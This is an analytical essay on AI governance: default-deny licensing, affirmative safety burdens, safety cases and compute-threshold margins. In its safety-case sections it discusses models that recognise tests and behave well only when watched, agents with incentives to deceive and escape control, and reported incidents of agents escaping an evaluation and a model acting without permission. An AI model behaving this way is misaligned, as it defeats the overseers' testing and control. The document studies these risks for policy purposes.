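A regulator that refused every application in the example above would turn away 9,900 safe systems to stop 100 dangerous ones. Some of the safe ones might have led to new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets, though people could keep using existing models.

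Refusing a model often only delays its benefits, so B should be the cost of the delay, not the model's whole value. If a model is worth $10 billion and a year's delay costs $1 billion, the loss needed to justify refusing it after a clean result falls from about $4.5 trillion to $445 billion. This argument is weaker if the regulator doesn't know what evidence would change its mind, because the delay then has no end.

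Foreign rivals also weaken the case for refusal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If there is a three-in-four chance that a foreign rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, refusal prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, but the country that refuses still gives up the whole benefit. Its break-even ratio rises fourfold, from 445 to about 1,780. This gives countries a good reason to make licensing international, and to expect less from it if they act alone.

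### Whom a licence burdens

Licensing can protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, from smaller competitors. How serious this is depends on where the licensing band starts. About 30 models had passed ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so its training licence would apply mainly to rich companies. The band in the draft treaty starts a thousand times lower. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a training run on 16 H100s could reach that level for about $8,000. A university group could spend that much on one experiment, which would need inspectors from two governments.

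The usual proposal for reducing the burden of licensing is to make exceptions, such as a presumption of approval for medical work. This would probably help, but work covered by such a presumption is approved by default instead of refused. Planners have to choose between a low limit that requires licenses for many harmless runs and a high one that leaves more potentially dangerous runs unlicensed.

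Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies instead of models, perhaps those that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. Small developers would be exempt, and regulators could examine activities that a model licence might miss, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets. This approach would suit an industry in which only a few big spenders can produce dangerous systems. If better methods let a small developer produce one, the rules would not cover it.

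Licensing also gives governments the power to monitor training and track researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse it. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison assumes that superintelligence is coming soon. People who doubt this have more reason to worry about the powers that governments would gain immediately.

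### Regulators who can't judge the evidence

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argue that technical and institutional limits could keep disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules from achieving their aims, and that these rules might conflict with other goals. Licensing is especially vulnerable to technical limits because someone has to decide what a developer must prove.

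The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this concern. It finds that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework rely on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable ones), and a pool of certified assessors. The institute expects building them to take several years.

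If officials can't tell whether a system is safe, default-deny licensing requires them to refuse it. Their uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, who has a reason to produce better evidence. A list of permitted techniques also reduces the expertise inspectors need, because comparing code with a list is easier than predicting what a new model will be able to do.

In practice, though, an agency that can't judge applications will come under pressure to stop refusing them. Its staff may start to rely on the applicant's own explanation, especially if the applicant employs most of the people who understand the technology. One possible source of expertise is the national AI safety institutes, which ControlAI wants to turn into regulators with licensing powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's institute should instead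 remain a technical body without regulatory powers, so that it can concentrate on the science of testing. A country that follows this advice will need another source of expertise for its licensing agency.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are hard to fit into a licensing system. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as an AI model, a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A regulator who demanded such a guarantee would therefore have to end direct access to models, leaving most people with a restricted service run by a company. The essay also warns that the effects of such regulation may be impossible to undo.

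This challenges the calculation above, which assumes that the regulator can reverse a refusal next year. If licensing leaves a few companies in permanent control of AI, refusal also does irreversible harm. But the regulator can require evidence that catastrophic harm is very unlikely, rather than proof that a model can never cause any harm, and many useful models might meet that standard.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, licensing can do little. ControlAI's application licence would be hard to enforce on people who download a model and modify it at home. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models that already exist, so their treaty limits only how much further those models may be trained. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those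 with systemic risk. For approval to be effective for open models, a plan has to require it before publication, and preferably before training.

### Signs that licensing has stopped working

A licensing system can keep processing applications long after it has stopped refusing dangerous ones, and a high approval rate is one possible sign of this. In the example above, the test raises an alarm for 1,070 of 10,000 applications, so a regulator who refused only those would approve about 89%. A regulator who approved 99% would be ignoring most of the alarms. But an approval rate can also be high because developers withdraw weak applications or fix problems before they apply. To check, auditors can submit a few test applications with serious hidden faults and count how many the inspectors approve.

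Exceptions can also grow until they matter more than the rule. An exception for medical research might expand to cover a general model that a company describes as a medical assistant. It would be better to publish the share of all licensed computation that runs under an exception than the number of exceptions, since one large run can use more computation than thousands of small ones. It would also help to give every exception an end date, so that someone has to approve it again.

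The most serious failure would be a developer doing dangerous work without applying for a license. The licensing office's statistics wouldn't show this, even if the office handled every application perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder's computer could refuse access because every request had to go through it, but a developer with enough chips can start a training run without asking anyone. Somebody therefore has to use chip records and inspections to look for developers who haven't applied. A report of no unlicensed training is very weak evidence if nobody has inspected an unlicensed site for a year.

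## Making developers show that a system is safe

A licensing agency that refuses by default still needs a standard for approval. Under an affirmative safety burden, the developer must show that the risk is acceptably low, so missing evidence counts against the developer. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes such a burden for advanced AI. The regulator lists the catastrophes it worries about and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer must present evidence that its work stays below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for.

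A regulator would also have to say what period each limit covers and whether it applies to each model or to all models combined. If 100 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 1%.

The idea comes from older industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can't test this directly, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and from their knowledge of how those parts work together. AI developers have no comparable understanding of how a neural network produces its behaviour, so it is much harder for them to show that a system is safe.

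### The burden of proof and the default

An affirmative safety burden requires developers to prove that a system is safe, while default-deny licensing prohibits the system until officials approve it. A law can have either rule without the other. The American drug law of 1938 placed the burden on manufacturers but treated an application as approved if officials did not act on it. Conversely, a law could make every developer wait for approval but require officials to grant it unless they could prove danger. A plan needs both rules if danger can go undetected, because without default-deny licensing an unread application is approved, and without the safety burden officials must approve any system whose danger they have failed to find.

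Some recent American proposals leave the government to prove that a system is dangerous. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft from October 2026 under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a middle course that senators were discussing in September, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters couldn't establish what "reasonable" would mean.

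By 30 November, the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had publicly supported something closer to requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's outline for a law would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

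Both proposals require developers to show that a model is safe only if it measures above a capability threshold. If a measurement wrongly puts a model below the threshold, its developer never has to show that it is safe. A planner can avoid this by imposing the requirement on every training run above a certain size, regardless of how capable the resulting model is thought to be.

### How a safety case works

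Developers in other industries often meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Under the older approach, developers only had to follow fixed design rules, and critics said this gave them little reason to think about the safety of the whole system.

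Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into a scope, an objective, an argument and evidence. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The paper sketches a case for a typical chatbot, purely as an illustration. Applied to biological weapons, it might go like this:

1. **Scope:** Anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff.
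2. **Objective:** The chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million per year.
3. **Argument:** The model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried. To do so, it would need at least one of several dangerous skills, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and it has none of them.
4. **Evidence:** Experts chose the list of skills. The developer's own tests and an outside team of attackers failed to get the model to show any of them. A forecast suggests that better prompts and tools won't change this within a year.

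The case expires when the model improves by more than the forecast allowed for, and the developer then has to write a new one.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately. The experts may have left a dangerous skill off the list. A model with none of the listed skills might still pose a risk above 1 in 10 million, because a list of skills doesn't provide a probability. The tests may have missed a skill the model has. These gaps are easier to find in a written argument than in test results alone, which is the best reason to require the argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

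### Arguments that depend on detecting danger

If a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, that argument is only as reliable as the tests for the skill. The plan then depends on detecting danger again, although an inconclusive test now counts against the developer. Developers will also be unable to make this argument once models gain dangerous skills. Buhl and colleagues expect them to argue instead that safeguards are effective, or that the system won't use its skills to cause a catastrophe.

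Confinement is one such safeguard, and an inspector can check parts of it without judging the model, such as whether the training cluster has an internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on confinement during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. It considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access and inside several layers of isolation. But whether those layers hold depends on how good the model is at breaking out, so OpenAI has its strongest models attack them, which is another capability test. After OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

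Good behaviour in tests is weak support for a developer's claim that a model won't misuse its skills, because a deceptive model would behave well too. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing whether the developer can detect deception from a model's internal workings. Examiners would prepare two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when it thinks someone is watching, and the developer would have to identify that one. A harder version would use 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. This would show how often the developer's method works before anyone relies on it, although planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

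Other arguments rest on how the developer built the system. A developer might show from its records that it removed virology papers from the training data, though the model could still infer some of the missing knowledge from related material. A mathematical proof that a system always stays within certain limits would be much stronger. The proof wouldn't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious about the finished model, but someone would have to check that its assumptions hold in the real world. Wasil and colleagues found few such guarantees for frontier systems.

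### What a series of clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean trials that a system with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

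| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product. A model that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

A single failure in 30,000 trials weakens the result considerably, because the tester can then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300. If the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the tester strictly speaking has to start again, since the earlier trials tested a different system. The trials also need to resemble real use and be independent of each other, and asking the same question in 30,000 slightly different ways is closer to one trial than to 30,000.

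The calculation breaks down if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as evaluators already fear. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 then tell the tester anything about real use, so the tester can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. More generally, if the model recognises a share r of the tests, the 95% limit is

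failure rate in real use < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

The limit becomes useless as r approaches 1, and if the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can rule out any failure rate. Testers rarely know r, and a model that hides its misbehaviour may also hide that it has recognised the test. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking would help only if it detects recognition that the model doesn't mention.

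### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue in the journal *Science* that developers shouldn't build some systems at all, because testing is unlikely to reveal whether they are dangerous. The other authors are Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their effect on a distant goal. One example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that gives a system a numerical reward for good results, if the agent learns to plan for as much reward as possible over a long period. Their argument goes roughly like this:

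1. Such an agent can get more reward if humans can't withhold it.
2. If the agent is capable enough and has the opportunity, it therefore has an incentive to escape human control, and to deceive people until it can.
3. Long-term planning agents with other goals have a similar incentive, because people could interfere with those goals too.
4. A capable agent with this incentive has a reason to behave well whenever misbehaving would get it caught, so tests are unlikely to reveal the danger.
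5. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The fourth premise leaves testers with a dilemma. Good behaviour in a test that gives the agent no real chance of escaping control shows little about what it would do if it had one, but a test that offers a real chance could itself cause the catastrophe.

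The first premise is easier to doubt. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but it might produce a collection of useful habits rather than a planner that cares about the reward itself. A developer could also accept the first four premises and look for evidence that doesn't come from behaviour, such as a proof or a reliable way to read the model's internal workings. Good enough evidence of this kind would undermine the case for a ban.

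Events in 2026 support parts of the argument. In the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation itself led to harm. However, tests showed that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled its release, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Today's models evidently don't hide all of their bad behaviour. But if a more capable successor passed the same tests, it would be hard to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the model had learned to hide it.

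Someone also has to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". If officials judged this from a finished agent, the ban would depend on the tests that, according to the argument, they can't trust. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, which can apply before the agent exists.

### Acting when nobody can rule out danger

Companies already shift the burden of proof in some decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, whereas an ordinary if-then plan would require them only for models that had clearly reached it.

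In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights and misuse of the model for weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but it couldn't rule that out, as it had been able to for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

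A more disruptive case followed in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold later that month. OpenAI had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence about how its models behaved. Its new monitoring increased the computation needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, so the precaution seems to have been justified.

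Precaution helps most when tests are ambiguous, because developers don't have to wait for a clear answer before adding safeguards. It helps much less when a test gives a clear but wrong result, because developers think they have ruled the danger out. These decisions were also voluntary, and developers still have the same reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Safety cases for training runs

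Most safety cases are about releasing a system, but a model may also cause harm during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

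IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This applies default-deny inside a company, because inaction pauses training. However, the managers with vetoes would still work for a company that wants the model finished.

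By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
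- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Dividing the case this way shows how much it depends on the monitors. If they couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence of safety. Evidence about incentives comes partly from training data and records, so it depends less on detecting an attempt.

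Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

### When the paperwork hides a bad argument

Outside review matters because a safety case can look thorough and still be badly wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of a recent safety case for the Nimrod fleet, which included a log of hazards and which an independent adviser had approved.

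Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the work had been badly flawed. The people involved assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, didn't check the work properly.

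After the space shuttle Challenger disaster, Richard Feynman criticised the use of earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, in a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote. Seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a catastrophe, but nobody fully understood the problem, so those flights did not show that the next one would be safe. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it argued that a new model must be safe because millions of people had used the previous one without a catastrophe.

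A regulator could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", partly to stop their writers from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe. The regulator should also publish the number of unresolved hazards and refuse any case that merely promises further work on a serious hazard. Officials don't have to discover the danger themselves when developers must show that a system is safe, but they still have to recognise a bad argument.

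### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Nuclear designers have met limits on risk of the kind that Wasil and colleagues propose, which is evidence against the objection that a burden of proof would amount to a total ban. The objection would hold if regulators demanded a guarantee of no harm.

A developer with limited evidence can also ask for permission for more limited use. Suppose it has run 3,000 trials without a failure, which support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A regulator could approve 100 supervised uses, with at most 0.1 expected failures, and allow more as the record improves. This approach suits failures that people can recover from, such as an agent deleting a company's files, but not failures that could be catastrophic the first time.

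For the most dangerous systems, the objection is partly right. Buhl and colleagues say that developers don't yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If a regulator required developers to show that the risk of losing control was below 1 in 100,000, they might be unable to for many years. The requirement would then act as a ban until someone found better evidence. Cohen and colleagues would consider that the right result for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. People who think the risk is tiny could reasonably ask the regulator to specify in advance what evidence would be enough.

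## Setting fixed limits well below the suspected danger point

With a fixed limit on training computation, officials don't have to judge a safety case. If a rule forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an inspector only has to find out how large a run is. Whoever sets the limit still has to guess where danger begins, but can leave a margin for error. If planners suspect that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and set the limit at 10^24, the margin is a factor of 100. This protects them if their guess was somewhat too high, and gives them time as better methods reduce the computation needed to reach the danger point.

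### Why plans count computation

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a limit on capabilities would be ideal. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain.

Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will need before they start, so few would break the rule by accident. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it learns from. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just under 10^24.

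Counting operations still requires some rules, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision and do less precise operations faster. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also check how fast chips exchange data with their memory and with each other, but only as a secondary measure. These speeds affect what a cluster can train, but they vary too much to make a clear trigger.

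Nobody can calculate the danger point in a similar way. Scaling laws are observed relationships between training computation and how well a model predicts text, and companies use them to plan large runs from small experiments. MIRI explains that these laws can't be used to find where danger begins, because nobody has a reliable way to convert prediction errors into real-world abilities such as AI research. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its own limit as a gamble that the methods and data available before the treaty can't produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP.

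### Limits a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* lists these limits for the four plans:

| Plan | Training forbidden above | Approval needed above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOPS, ban above 10^19 |
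| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOPS, ban above 10^20 |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so they may not have meant it as a ban.

The outright limits differ partly because the plans rely on them to different degrees. A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human require approval from 10^25 FLOP, so officials can refuse a dangerous run well below the outright limit of 10^27. But if danger began at 10^26, that limit would be ten times too high, and safety would depend entirely on officials refusing the right runs. Scher and colleagues forbid most of the training that the other two plans would license, because they don't think anyone, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

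MIRI also chose a low number because it expected the treaty to take effect one or two years later, when the same 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It doesn't insist on the exact numbers and expects negotiators to revisit them.

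Andrea Miotti has proposed limits at both ends of the range. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) suggested a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21, and expected the limits to need lowering as methods improved. The following year, he and his colleagues proposed a ban above 10^27 and licences from 10^25 in *A Narrow Path*. GPT-4 had already passed 10^24 FLOP when Miotti wrote the first proposal, so the growth of AI models can't fully explain the change. A higher limit is also easier for companies and governments to accept, which may have played a part.

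### How long a margin lasts

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for any given capability by r every year. If danger begins at D FLOP today, it will begin at D / r^t after t years. A limit of L FLOP stops being low enough when D / r^t = L. Writing M for the margin, D / L, this happens when r^t = M, so

t = ln(M) / ln(r)

If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, the margin M is 100. If methods improve threefold every year, the margin lasts ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table also covers faster rates, a sudden advance and a smaller margin.

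| Yearly improvement in methods | Margin of 100 | Margin of 100, with one sudden 7.2-fold advance | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold margin could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

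MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Aaron Scher, the treaty draft's first author, has since argued that the rate for catching up with a capability somebody has already reached might be as high as 60-fold a year. The 6-fold and 16-fold rows use rates between the older figure and his.

The two estimates measure different things. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If an existing large model is already dangerous, a covert project might copy its abilities with few resources, so the faster rates are the ones to plan for. If no existing model is dangerous, there is none to copy, and the slower rates seem more plausible. Planners don't know which case applies, so it would be unwise to rely on the full 4.2 years.

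Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An equally large advance would shrink a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about such advances because they might come with little warning, whereas steady threefold progress would give plenty.

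The margin starts shrinking as soon as the limit is chosen. If governments take two years to bring a treaty into force, threefold yearly progress will have cut a 100-fold margin to about 11-fold by the day the treaty takes effect. Progress of 16-fold a year would have eliminated the margin by then.

Making the margin ten times larger lets an unchanged limit last only 2.1 years longer at the threefold rate and about seven months longer at the 60-fold rate. For the limit to last the 20 years that A Narrow Path aims for, the margin would have to be a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, even at the threefold rate. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP today, the limit would then be about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in half a minute. Over decades, governments would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly or slow the improvement in methods by restricting research.

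### What the training total leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run, for example through post-training, the additional training a model gets after its first and largest run. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving finished models, including fine-tuning and better prompts. They estimated that most of these methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A twentyfold gain would reduce a margin from 100 to 5, which would last about a year and a half at the threefold annual rate.

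Scher and colleagues would cap further training of any model that predates the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. Keep the Future Human instead counts the computation used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, toward the model's total, so a model that had already used 10^27 FLOP would have no allowance left. Both rules stop a developer from continuing a large training run under another name, but neither can prevent a small amount of clever post-training from having a large effect.

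Inference, or running a finished model, is a bigger gap. Some models give better answers when they use more computation on a question, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, but none of this adds to the training total. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. That view is harder to defend after METR's finding that AI systems caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Some of the models that the treaty would let people keep using could now help find the methods that erode its margin. Scher and colleagues warned that if such models appeared before a treaty, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. Keep the Future Human's example already limits inference to 10^20 FLOP per second.

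Developers can also use a large model's outputs to train a small one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a second model with 10^23 FLOP. If an inspector counts only the second run, the small model looks harmless. Keep the Future Human would count both runs, so the small model's total would be just over 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This rule would work only if inspectors knew where the training data came from. A covert project could collect answers from a public model and claim that people wrote them.

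### A filter for scrutiny or a ban

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, supports using them to select models for closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. It argues that training compute is the best first filter available, and points out that officials can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. But because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler don't think it should determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a way to identify which models to regulate.

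In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that current compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, because smaller models often outperform older, larger ones and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale.

MIRI accepts much of this criticism when explaining its limits. It cites Hooker on the loose connection between computation and capability, the uncertain effects of post-training and inference, and the difficulty of counting FLOP consistently. But it argues that computation would track capability better under its treaty, which also restricts research into new methods. It thinks uncertainty about the danger point is another reason to set the limit low.

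Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Supporters of a low limit accept that it will ban many harmless models, as long as very few dangerous ones fall below it. This is a reasonable answer if people think the danger is catastrophic. But it doesn't address her point that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, because a limit that is low enough today may be too high in two years.

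Other rules have had similar problems. An article from the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that fails because its proxy stops working as intended, and examines compute thresholds as one possible case. In 1999, American export controls on powerful computers briefly covered a new Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, because ordinary machines had caught up with the number in the rules. That mistake inconvenienced Apple's customers, but an outdated limit on AI training would cover too little rather than too much, and dangerous training would become legal without any change in the law.

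### What a low limit costs

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under the treaty, nobody could train another one of that size without an exception. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies far from the frontier. By comparison, the European Union imposes extra duties on developers from 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies from 10^26, but neither law forbids training above those levels.

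MIRI concedes that setting the limit too low would waste a huge amount of value. The amount depends on which models people would otherwise have built. Exceptions could preserve some specialised uses, such as medical tools, but a better general assistant would be illegal even if it were safe.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI notes that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips. Lowering the limit to gain a larger margin therefore requires governments to look for smaller projects.

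Progress may also jump when governments lift the limit. Suppose they hold it at 10^24 FLOP for several years while companies keep buying chips to run existing models. By the end, the largest company has enough chips for a training run of 10^28 FLOP. Lifting the limit would allow a 10,000-fold increase in training compute at once. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, more than six years of growth could happen in one step. Researchers would have no models of intermediate size to study.

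Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. An increase of about 0.25% a day would raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP in ten years. But automatic increases would continue even if a danger had gone unnoticed, so each stage should need fresh approval. Limiting the supply of chips would also help. The treaty draft allows its Executive Council to cap annual production of AI chips, mainly so that a country can't stockpile them and then withdraw from the treaty.

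### Watching for better methods

Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerously large". Even so, the two governments disagreed for years about how to verify yields, and the treaty came into force only in 1990. Unlike a 150-kiloton explosion, AI development within a fixed limit can become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve, so overseers must keep measuring algorithmic progress to know how much of the margin remains.

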